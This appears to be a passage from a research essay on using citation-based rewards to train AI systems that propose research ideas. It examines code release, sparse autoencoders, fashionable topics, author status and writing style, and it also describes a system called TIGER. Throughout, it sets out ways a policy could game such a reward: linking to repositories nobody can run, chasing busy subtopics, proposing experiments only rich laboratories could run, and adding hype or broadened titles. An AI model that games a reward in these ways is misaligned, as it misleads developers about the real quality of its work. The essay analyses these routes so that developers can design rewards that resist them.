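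The evidence from other fields is mixed. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) finds that code was associated with more citations after adjusting for the age of the papers. Without that adjustment, papers with code had a median of 3 citations and papers without it had 5, but the papers with code were younger. *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (2024) finds 20.2% more citations for papers released early as preprints and 4.3% more for those that shared data, but no significant difference for shared code.

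These results could differ because machine learning researchers routinely run each other's methods, so releasing code leads more directly to citations. None of the results shows that releasing code causes citations. Large laboratories can afford engineers to tidy up their code, and their papers might be well cited anyway. Authors may also put more effort into the code for papers they expect to succeed. A conference could test for a causal effect by offering programming help to a random half of the accepted papers that have no code.

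The value of citations as a reward for releasing code depends on why papers with code are cited more. If people cite them because they use the code, a policy that learns to release working code learns something valuable, but if code is only a mark of well-funded laboratories, a policy could collect the same reward by linking to a repository that nobody can run.

### Finding uptake in later papers

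Papers with Code, which linked papers to their code and listed the best results on each benchmark, was for years the easiest source of data on methods. Meta closed it in July 2025. *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), from the competing site CodeSOTA, reports that the leaderboards are gone and the old address leads to Hugging Face's list of trending papers. A frozen copy of the data remains public, so developers can still use it for older papers.

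Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, has been building a replacement. AI agents extract results from papers, and he checks them himself. He started with papers he already knew to be influential, and the site ranks trending papers by how quickly their repositories gain stars. Labels from the site would therefore favour work that was already popular, and bought stars could affect the ranking.

A developer can also measure method uptake from the text of later papers. The developer first collects every name for a method and finds the later papers that use one of those names or cite the original paper. A language model then reads each paper's methods and results and decides whether the authors ran the method, modified it, compared against it or only mentioned it. Where code is available, the developer can check whether it calls the method. Counting each research group once prevents repeated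 use by one prolific laboratory from looking like widespread adoption.

The accuracy of this whole procedure is uncertain. Hicsonmez and colleagues did something similar with repositories, using a small language model to judge whether each one contained training code and acknowledged earlier repositories. They adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched human ones for 100 papers, and report that few errors remained. But agreement on the papers used for tuning doesn't show how often the model is wrong about others. Even a perfect score on 100 new papers would be compatible with an error rate of about 3%.

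Even a perfect reader would miss some uptake, because authors stop naming methods that everyone uses, and companies often don't publish what they use. Recorded uptake is also very concentrated. In the data from Hicsonmez and colleagues, the most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements, so uptake is of little use for comparing most of the others.

### Sparse autoencoders

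Alignment research has a good test case for uptake as a measure of quality. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person can understand. If $x$ is the activity, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $f$ the list of feature strengths, one common version minimises

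$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises using many of them. Neither term measures whether the features match the concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

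By most measures of reuse, sparse autoencoders were a success, but they spread widely before anyone had settled whether they were useful. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders, and the company's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lists studies that used it to examine hallucinations, uncover secrets stored in a model and train safer models.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested classifiers on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that hadn't appeared in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activity, was nearly perfect. A classifier using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders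 further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues said that this one test would not have been enough to justify the decision on its own, but that other groups had found similar failures and the clear successes were mostly in narrow settings. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in the method, but expected it to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

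Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test didn't measure what its authors thought it did. He argued that even if an autoencoder separated a model's concepts perfectly, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a linear probe. One of the authors replied that a large gap on a task people care about still counts against the method. Both points seem right. The result is good evidence against using sparse autoencoders as classifiers, but weaker evidence against using them to find things nobody was looking for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends using them for discovery.

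Uptake of sparse autoencoders showed that researchers found them interesting and convenient. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, for example, shows how to load one in a few lines of code using the SAELens library. But uptake did not show that they worked better than simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that the promising earlier studies each examined a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that their own promising results repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Much of the uptake also came from people trying to improve sparse autoencoders, which shows interest in the method more than success with it.

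Uptake continued after the negative results. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released a much larger collection "in response to a surge of recent work". All six of its authors had also signed the negative report. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a tool can be worth sharing without being a breakthrough, but the tool's popularity had become a reason to make it even easier to use. Download counts wouldn't have tracked the change reliably either. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page records no downloads, because the weights are in separate repositories and the site doesn't track downloads for that page.

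A developer should separate research on a tool from research that uses it for something else, and give more weight to cases where the tool beat a strong alternative. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's similar shift towards measuring progress on concrete tasks.

### Findings that nobody can install

Reuse depends on cost as well as benefit. Suppose a method's real benefit is $b$, each researcher misjudges it by a random error with standard deviation 1, and they adopt it if the apparent benefit exceeds the cost $c$. The share who adopt it is then

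$$\Phi(b - c).$$

If a method has a benefit of 1 and takes 2 units of effort to adopt, 16% of researchers adopt it. If both the benefit and the effort are halved, 31% do. A policy rewarded for reuse could therefore earn more by making modest improvements to popular software than by developing a better method that takes weeks to set up. Some of this is desirable because ease of use is part of usefulness, but ease of use doesn't measure a method's importance.

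Theory, warnings and negative results often offer nothing to install. The careful paper showing that lie detectors fail on new subjects might stop dozens of groups from relying on one, but its reuse count would be zero. The report by Smith and colleagues had the same problem, but forum users can still recognise such work through votes and curation. LessWrong featured the post and, in the announcement, praised it for reporting negative results and for changing plans in response.

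Authors can sometimes turn a negative result into something reusable. Smith and colleagues point out that a task on which a method fails can become a test for later versions, and give an example that became part of a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The careful paper's new subjects could likewise become a test set. A developer could also look for later papers that remove repeated statements from their data and cite the warning as the reason. A proof or an argument about risk may not produce even that kind of visible change, so reuse is best kept as a reward for tools, datasets and methods.

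## Fashionable topics, herding and well-known authors

Two equally good papers can be received very differently because one covers a busier topic, got more attention early on, or has better-known authors. The effects of early attention and author reputation are forms of cumulative advantage, which is hard to study in science because nobody can release the same paper to several isolated research communities and compare how each receives it.

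### Songs in parallel worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created such worlds for songs. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight worlds, where people could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads in each world.

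Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. They were also less predictable, since a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. A search engine that puts highly cited papers first works similarly to that second experiment.

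Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The experiment measured quality by popularity among people who couldn't see the counts, so it shows how far social influence distorts independent preferences, but not whether those preferences were any good. Researchers have more reason than teenagers to examine what they choose, but Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and media attention add to it.

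A simple model shows how a better paper can lose. Give paper A a weight of 2 and paper B a weight of 1, because A is more appealing. Each new citation goes to one of the two with probability proportional to its weight, and then adds 1 to that weight. In the long run, A's share of the citations follows a Beta(2, 1) distribution, so

$$P(\text{A's share} < x) = x^2.$$

With $x = 1/2$, the better paper, A, ends up behind in a quarter of possible histories. Without the feedback, each citation would go to A with probability 2/3, and A would almost certainly lead after 100 citations. A longer citation window doesn't put A ahead in the histories where it falls behind, because A's share settles instead of drifting back towards 2/3.

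The result depends on how much one early citation counts. With starting weights of 20 and 10, A finishes ahead 97% of the time. It's unclear which starting weights are closer to research. Papers that appeared in two journals, which Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki compared, may be the nearest thing science has to parallel worlds, although the citation gap between the two copies partly reflects differences between the journals.

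A reward model trained on many pairs largely averages out this kind of luck. But it can learn to reward fashionable topics and well-known authors, because a paper's text shows its topic and often its authors' status.

### Why growing topics get more citations

A busy topic has more people who might cite a paper, but those people also write papers that compete for the same citations. Suppose a topic produces $N$ papers a year and each cites $k$ earlier papers on the topic. The papers from any one year then share about $Nk$ citations, an average of about $k$ each, however large $N$ is.

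Growth changes this. If output multiplies by $G$ each year, and authors cite work that is $L$ years old, the average becomes

$$kG^L.$$

If a topic doubles every year and citations arrive after two years, the average is $4k$. When the fashion passes and $G$ falls below 1, the average drops below $k$. Citations from outside the topic complicate this calculation, and the most-cited papers in large topics do get more citations. But a developer worried about fashion should look at how fast a topic was growing as well as how big it was.

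### A pair matched by broad field

Suppose machine learning consists of two subtopics of equal size. One doubles every year and the other stays constant, so papers in the first get four times as many citations. Paper quality is the same in both. Within each subtopic, log citations have a standard deviation of 1.1, which is close to published estimates, and a correlation of 0.5 with quality.

A developer matches papers by field and year, and both subtopics count as machine learning. When a pair contains one paper from each, the paper from the busy subtopic has more citations in

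$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 4}{1.1\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 81\%$$

of cases. If the paper from the quiet subtopic is one standard deviation better in quality, it still loses 73% of the time. To have an even chance it would have to be 2.5 standard deviations better, which puts it above 99% of the papers in its own subtopic.

About half of all pairs will contain papers from different subtopics. A reward model that used only each paper's subtopic, and picked at random when both papers came from the same one, would predict 66% of the labels correctly. A model that ranked papers by their exact quality and ignored subtopic would predict 64%. Training would therefore favour the first model, and its higher accuracy on held-out pairs would wrongly suggest that it was better at judging quality.

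Matching within subtopics removes the effect of topic in this example, so the paper that is one standard deviation better wins 66% of the time, whichever subtopic it is in. With broad matching, a policy could raise its reward just by moving its ideas into the busy subtopic. That subtopic may no longer be busy, since the labels reflect growth from several years earlier.

### The payoff for unusual work

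Fashion would do less harm if the research community also rewarded people for moving away from popular topics. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a preprint of a study published in 2015, tested whether it does in biomedical chemistry. They used about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network in which two chemicals are linked once a paper has mentioned both. A paper could repeat known links, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical that nobody had studied.

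| Type of paper | Average citations | Chance of success needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links | 8.38 | 100% |
| Adds a new link | 11.00 | 76% |
| Brings in a new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

The last column is relative to the chance that a repeat project leads to a publication. A scientist who only wanted citations should try for a new link if that project is at least 76% as likely to be published as a repeat project. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed that often, and conclude that conservative work is probably the better choice. They couldn't check this directly, because failed projects don't produce papers. They also treat any two chemicals in the same abstract as related, which will sometimes be wrong. Prizewinners' papers contained more new chemicals and links than usual, so the hope of exceptional recognition may explain why scientists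 take as many risks as they do.

The same citations that push scientists towards too little novelty could push an AI system towards too much. A reward model trained on published papers has no data on failed projects. It would learn that a new link brings 31% more citations and a new chemical 54% more, and would add that bonus to a proposal's reward before anyone had tested the idea. A scientist whose risky project fails may lose two years' work, but a policy rewarded for the proposal alone incurs no penalty. To counter this, a developer could multiply the predicted citations by a separate estimate of the chance that the project will work.

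### How long novel papers wait

The size of the novelty bonus also depends on the citation window. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured a paper's novelty from its reference list. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that had little in common:

$$\text{Novelty} = \sum_{\text{new pairs } i,j} (1 - \cos_{ij}).$$

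Here $\cos_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the two journals' records of which other journals they are cited alongside. It is near 1 for journals with similar records and 0 for journals with nothing in common. Only 11% of the papers from 2001 contained any new pair. A paper counts as highly novel in the study if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% of their field and year when citations were counted over 14 years, according to the researchers' summary on the economics site VoxEU. That would raise a 1% chance to about 1.4%. But when citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than other papers to reach the top 1%. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show a clear advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than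 those of the journals that published comparable papers.

The working paper *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) gives an example of a highly novel paper that took years to become highly cited. In 2004 Denk and Horstmann described a microscope that images the surface of a block of tissue, shaves off a thin slice and images the next layer, which made it practical to trace the connections between neurons. Their references contained 171 pairs of journals, nine of them new, and the paper's novelty score of 8.99 put it in the top 1%. It didn't join the most cited 1% in biology until 2012, so any citation window short enough to be convenient for a developer would have missed its eventual impact.

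Novel papers were highly cited only outside their own field. A label based on two years of citations from the home field would therefore put them at a disadvantage both by using a short window and by leaving out citations from other fields.

The choice of measure weakens the result a little. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years, which may favour combinations that were already becoming popular, although they checked whether this choice mattered. Other measures of novelty can also give different results. In one study mentioned in the working paper, papers that combined medical subject headings in unusual ways were cited by a wider range of fields but received fewer citations.

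### Crowded fields and old papers

New ideas may also have more trouble getting noticed in large fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers, its most cited works became more entrenched. New papers in large fields rarely became highly cited, and the few that did rarely gained attention gradually.

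Researchers may rely on the works everyone else already knows because nobody can read everything in a field that publishes tens of thousands of papers a year. A reward model trained on data from such a field would learn to score papers higher for resembling established work, and its training data would include few examples of new directions that gained acceptance slowly.

### AI tools and the narrowing of topics

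The adoption of AI in the natural sciences is a large recent case of fashion. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Papers that used AI received about twice as many citations a year as those that didn't. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't.

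Hao and colleagues then measured the range of topics these papers covered. They used a text model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, drew batches of papers, and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. It is sensitive to outliers, but a second measure, based on how evenly the papers were spread, gave a consistent result.

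Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups were following up the same result without building on each other's work. Citations were also more concentrated among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for the rest. The coefficient is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one paper has them all.

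The abstract states that AI "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63%, a figure that compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so this doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. For example, ambitious scientists may be quicker to take up AI. Most of the data predate large language models, so current tools could have a different effect.

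*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) gives a more favourable account, in which research that adopts AI is both more novel and more cited. The results depend strongly on how researchers adopt it. Impact is high and the subject matter is new when they adapt AI to their field instead of simply importing a tool. Both studies could be right, because a paper can be the first to combine a neural network with some problem in geology while hundreds of other papers do something similar with the same few large datasets.

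For a reward, the doubled citations matter more than the exact amount of narrowing. If using AI doubled every paper's count, and citations otherwise varied as in the earlier example of two subtopics, an AI paper would get more citations than an equally good paper without AI in about 70% of pairs. A policy asked for ideas in geology could learn to add a neural network to all of them, whether or not the problem needed one. Thousands of ideas from one policy trained on one reward would probably cluster more tightly than anything in these data, because human scientists differ in their tastes and training.

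### Perhaps the topic is crowded because it matters

Some effects of topic reflect real differences in importance. Researchers choose their topics with some care, and a problem that affects many people should attract more researchers. If thousands of groups adopt a new method because it works better, an improvement to that method helps those groups. Removing the influence of topic would therefore remove part of what a developer means by importance.

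The evidence doesn't rule out that concentrating on a few papers or topics can benefit a field. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that small fields may explore until they settle on a fruitful set of ideas, which then allows the field to grow. In that case, the entrenched papers would be a cause of growth and would deserve their fame. Hao and colleagues also accept that overlapping work can help with replication and lead to solid answers to central questions.

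But they found that AI spread to topics where data were plentiful, almost regardless of funding priorities or how much impact a topic already had. Some of the crowding therefore reflects what was easy to do, and questions about the origins of natural phenomena may be losing attention only because data on them are scarce.

Another paper on a very important topic may add little. Suppose the total value of $n$ papers on a topic is $V\ln(1+n)$, so that each new paper adds about $V/(1+n)$. A topic with $V = 100$ and 1,000 papers gains 0.10 from the next paper. A topic with $V = 10$ and 20 papers gains 0.48, nearly five times as much, though it is a tenth as important. Citations to past papers are a poor measure of what the next paper would add, because they reflect how much attention a topic has received rather than how much work remains.

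A developer can separate the two questions by using citations only to compare papers within a topic and asking experts which topics most need work. A few hundred topics would cover a field such as machine learning, so this takes far less work than having experts rate papers. Experts follow fashions too, but the developer can at least ask them about neglected problems, which citation counts can't reveal.

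### What a famous name is worth

The effect of author status is hard to isolate because well-known researchers often write better papers. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* (Siler, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2022) compared articles with others from the same journal and year, using 347 economics journals and three leading general science journals. Authors who had published in a journal before tended to be cited more than newcomers, but their advantage shrank with each further article. The journals were also more likely to publish someone again if their previous article had done well. Luck may therefore explain part of the decline, since a lucky first success makes an author more likely to be published again but doesn't make the next paper better.

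Experiments give clearer evidence because they can change the author's name while keeping the paper the same. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known research associate. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the associate's. The effect is very large, but the experiment used only one manuscript and an extreme contrast in fame.

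*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) found smaller but still substantial effects across a whole computer science conference. Each submission had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. These effects would raise an even chance of a favourable recommendation to 62%, 61% and 68% respectively.

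Names seem to matter most when people have little time. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, announces new proposals by email, and for a period it replaced authors' names with "et al." when there were unusually many. In *Status, Quality, and Attention*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) used this practice to study the effect of names, and found that visible names could explain up to three-quarters of the gap in publication between high-status and low-status authors. The effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed a screening and received closer scrutiny. Most citations come from people who have looked at a paper only briefly, so names probably affect citations much as they affected the unscreened proposals.

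Direct evidence on citations suggests a smaller effect. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, studied biomedical scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment. Citations to papers they had written before the appointment rose compared with citations to similar papers by other scientists, but the increase was small and short-lived. It was larger when the paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had been less well known. The result probably understates the advantage a famous author has over an unknown one when a paper first appears, because these scientists were already successful and many readers had already formed a view of their earlier papers.

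### Matching within narrow topics

The first correction is to match papers by narrow topic, which removes most of the advantage of working on a growing topic, as in the example above. This leaves the effect of author status and some of the effect of timing, since the first paper in a boom can collect citations from all the later ones.

Narrow matching can even increase the effect of status. Siler and colleagues cite research in which an award raised citations to the winner's earlier papers and drove other scientists out of neighbouring work. A close match for a prizewinner's paper is likely to come from that neighbouring work, so the citation gap between the two papers would include both the winner's gain and the neighbour's loss.

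### Hiding names

A developer can also remove names and affiliations before the reward model reads a paper. This is worth doing, but it is much less effective than hiding names from reviewers. When a conference hides names, most reviewers judge the work without knowing who wrote it, unless they have seen the preprint. A reward model's label still reflects how citing authors responded to the names, because they had already seen them.

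The model can then recover status from the text. A paper that describes a month of training on thousands of chips almost certainly comes from one of a few laboratories, and an internal dataset or a run of references to one group's earlier work can be just as revealing. Suppose well-known laboratories get 50% more citations for the same paper. They write 80% of the papers that describe a very large training run and 5% of the rest. A model that never sees a name will still predict higher citations for the large runs, by a factor of

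$$\exp\big((0.80 - 0.05)\ln 1.5\big) \approx 1.36.$$

The policy has no reputation of its own, but it can earn this 36% bonus by proposing experiments that only a rich laboratory could run. Deleting computing budgets from the text would remove only one of many clues to a laboratory's wealth.

It may work better to show the reward model the author's status during training, then give it the same status for every output it scores. This makes the model less likely to infer status from the compute budget. It doesn't fully separate status from quality, because better-funded laboratories may use their chips to run better experiments.

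### Comparing papers by the same author

Pairing two papers by the same author removes the effect of whatever stays constant about that person, including most of their reputation and much of their writing skill, so the developer no longer has to measure status.

However, an author's reputation can change between two papers, for example if they wrote one as a student and the other after winning a prize. Co-authors can also differ, and a junior researcher's most cited paper may be the one written with a famous colleague. Choosing papers from within a year or two of each other, with similar co-authors, reduces both problems. The topics may still differ, and an author who moves into a fashionable area will seem to have improved. Requiring both papers to be on the same narrow topic would remove that effect but leave far fewer pairs.

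The pairs that remain come mostly from prolific authors. Someone with 100 papers provides $100 \times 99/2 = 4{,}950$ possible pairs, while someone with three papers provides only three. Without a limit on pairs per author, the reward model would mainly learn what distinguishes the better-known papers of a few very productive people.

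## Writing style, readability and titles

A policy can very easily change its own style, and pairing papers by the same author can't prevent this. So a style effect too small to matter to a librarian can matter a lot in a reward.

### Titles

*The advantage of short paper titles* (Letchford, Moat and Preis, 2015) analyzes the 20,000 most cited papers from each year from 2007 to 2013, 140,000 in total. Papers with shorter titles had slightly more citations in every year. For 2010, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was −0.07, so, ignoring ties, the paper with the shorter title had more citations in $(1 + 0.07)/2 = 53.5\%$ of pairs. Adjusting for the journal lowers this figure to 51% and removes the relationship for papers from 2011 to 2013.

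Much of the link between shorter titles and more citations seems to come from differences between journals. Journals that published papers with shorter titles had more citations per paper, perhaps because some prestigious journals limit title length. The sample also leaves out the roughly 99% of papers that weren't among the most cited.

*An analysis of the titles of papers submitted to the UK REF* explains that authors often use a colon to join a catchy phrase to an informative one, or a question mark to arouse interest. *The relationship between manuscript title structure and success* covers about 2,400 papers from a single ecology journal and finds no effect of title length. It also finds that neither subtitles nor questions made a detectable difference to citations, and that amusing titles made none among papers with subtitles.

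However, papers that named a species or genus in the title had 6.5 fewer citations on average, probably because fewer people are interested in a study of one organism. A policy rewarded for citations could increase its reward by leaving the organism out of the title, just as the lie-detector paper could avoid mentioning that it tested a single dataset. The title would then suggest broader findings than the study supports.

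Some journals ban titles that state a finding, such as "Language models know when they lie". *Do declarative titles affect readers’ perceptions of research findings?* reports a randomised trial of such titles, but it was too small to support or challenge the bans.

### Abstracts and jargon

Writing guides tell scientists to keep abstracts short and simple. Weinberger, Evans and Allesina (2015), in *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, tested this advice on more than a million abstracts from eight disciplines, comparing each with others from the same journal. Shorter abstracts had fewer citations, and so did those with more common or easy words. Abstracts with superlatives or words that signal novelty or importance had more citations.

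These effects are small. A difference of one standard deviation in a feature changed citations by between −7.2% (for shorter abstracts in geology) and +4.6% (for words such as "novel" in mathematics). If log citations have a standard deviation of 1.1, as before, a 4% gain puts a paper ahead of an equally good one only 51% of the time. But a policy can change many features at once. If it moved ten of them by two standard deviations each, and each standard deviation raised citations by 4%, the paper's predicted citations would rise by a factor of $1.04^{20} \approx 2.2$, enough to put it ahead 69% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the features overlap and extreme versions would put readers off, but a reward model trained on ordinary abstracts might not learn these limits.

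Weinberger and colleagues suggest that papers with long, detailed abstracts are cited more because they match more searches. They didn't test this, but if they are right, there is no reason to give a policy's output the same bonus, because nobody searches for an idea that exists only in a training run.

The evidence on jargon is mixed. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 articles on cave research and found that those with more jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. According to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021), none of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because very few papers about caves are likely to have that many citations.

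In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) studied 19 fields and separated specialised words from ordinary words with a specialised meaning, such as "bias" in electronics. Abstracts with more specialised words had fewer citations in nine fields, including computer science, and more in six, including physics and mathematics. In computer science, however, abstracts with more ordinary words used in a specialised sense had more citations. In all 19 fields, the citations to abstracts with more specialised words were spread less widely across disciplines.

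These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a word can be common in everyday language or common in a field's papers. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for authors, recommends the terms that related papers use most, and cites evidence that papers with such terms in their abstracts are cited more. These terms may make a paper easier to find, since a researcher might search for "interpretability" and never for an easier word.

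These results are all correlations. Veresoglou and Agathokleous's *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology* points out that native English speakers may both favour certain ways of writing and be cited more for other reasons. It nevertheless suggests that authors could use text analysis to optimise their manuscripts for citations. A policy trained with predicted citations as its reward would do this automatically, whether or not the style causes citations.

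### An experiment with edited papers

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, tested the effect of writing by changing the writing but not the research. They collected 30 papers from economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. One improved the structure and the other polished the sentences, and the students checked that the meaning hadn't changed.

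Thirty economists then each judged ten papers, five in the original version and five in the edited one. No economist saw both versions of a paper or knew about the editing, and only six guessed that the study was about writing. A separate group of 18 writing experts rated the writing in the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations higher. The economists, who were judging the research, also rated the edited versions higher.

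| Papers | Change in rated quality (standard deviations) | Change in stated chance of accepting for a conference |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.20 | +8.4 percentage points |
| The 15 worst written | +0.29 | +11.1 |
| The 15 best written | +0.12 | +5.8 |

The changes for the best-written papers aren't statistically significant, but neither is the difference between the two groups. If ratings are roughly normal, a gain of 0.20 standard deviations puts a paper ahead of an equally good one in $\Phi(0.2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 56\%$ of pairs.

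The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, so the result applies best to quick decisions, such as whether to cite a paper after reading its introduction. Writing may matter less to someone who spends a week checking the data. Feld and colleagues found only one earlier experiment of this kind, from 1980, in which reviewers read conclusions from four management papers and preferred the harder-to-read versions. The newer experiment is more convincing because it used full papers, more of them, and professional editors. Neither experiment included machine learning papers, but AI reviewers have also given higher scores to papers that a language model reworded.

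### Complex prose after ChatGPT

Good academic prose used to take time and skill, so it was some evidence that the authors had been careful. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined whether this changed once a model could write such prose in seconds. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with the human authors', and used the differences to flag abstracts that a language model had probably helped write. Their data cover 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024.

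After their first flagged abstract, authors' output rose relative to similar authors who had none. The increase was 36% in a repository for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in one for biology and 60% in one for the social sciences. These figures may overstate the tools' effect, because people who are about to write more papers may also be more likely to try the tools.

Kusumegi and colleagues then measured writing complexity from sentence length and syllables per word. Among preprints without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. The relationship was reversed among AI-assisted preprints. The same reversal appeared in review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, and for promotional language as well as complexity.

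Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. This is plausible, but they measure quality by publication and review scores, which also depend on how reviewers react to the writing. Some reviewers may recognise a chatbot's style and mark the paper down for it. The AI-text detector also misses text that authors have edited heavily, so very complex writing among the flagged papers may indicate that authors pasted in the output unchanged. Under either explanation, complexity would predict lower scores for AI-assisted papers, but only under the second would it reflect how carefully the research was done.

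*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found a turning point in 2024, when vocabulary became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler. A measure that combines word length and sentence length, like the one Kusumegi and colleagues used, partly hides this change.

This complicates the choice of training data. Few of the citations and reviews of papers from before 2023 involved AI, but a reward model trained on those papers would learn that complex writing is a good sign. It would then score a policy whose text is all written by a language model, and in such text complexity may be a bad sign. Newer papers would reduce this mismatch, but their labels contain more AI-drafted citations and reviews. The data from Kusumegi and colleagues also predate today's models, so the relationship may have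 changed again.

### When good writing deserves credit

The effect of writing shouldn't all be treated as bias. An author who can't explain a method in simple terms may not understand it, and a confusing paper is harder to check or build on. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* gives the example of "UA", which has 18 meanings in medicine. Feld and colleagues argue that reviewers shouldn't ignore writing, because it is an important part of a paper's quality. Some of the higher ratings in their experiment may have been more accurate, if the edited introductions helped hurried economists see a contribution they would otherwise have missed.

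A language model can write a fluent account of a flawed experiment, so its fluency is little evidence of clear thinking. But clarity makes a paper more useful to readers, whoever wrote it. A developer can score the research and the writing separately, judging the research from a version with neutral wording and giving the original a small, capped bonus for clarity. Without the cap, a policy could make up for a weak idea by explaining it well. One way to measure clarity is to check whether another researcher can describe the method correctly after reading the paper.

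### Neutral rewriting

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores ideas this way. It learns the preferences of individual researchers instead of citations, but the same step would work with a citation reward. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 research ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then used each reward model to train a small policy.

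Before the reward model scores an idea, another language model rewrites it in plain, restrained language. Its instructions are to remove hype, unsupported certainty and words such as "revolutionary" without changing the scientific content. The rewriter is frozen, meaning that it doesn't change during training. If $x$ is the original idea and $\tilde{x}$ the rewritten one, the reward is

$$R(x) = s(\tilde{x}) - p(x).$$

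Here $s$ is the predicted rating and $p$ is a sum of penalties. A separate frozen model scores the original for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, with a penalty of up to 1 point for each. The penalty is 2 points for wrong formatting and up to 2 points for excessive length. With a perfect rewriter, two ideas that differ only in hype would have the same $\tilde{x}$, so the policy could not raise the predicted rating by adding hype.

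Gu and colleagues tested each component by retraining the policy without it. GPT-5.6 Terra, the language model whose ratings had trained the reward model, then chose between ideas from the full system and the reduced one.

| Component removed | Pairs in which Terra preferred the full system |
|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 (59%) |
| Reward model | 51 of 76 (67%) |
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 (91%) |

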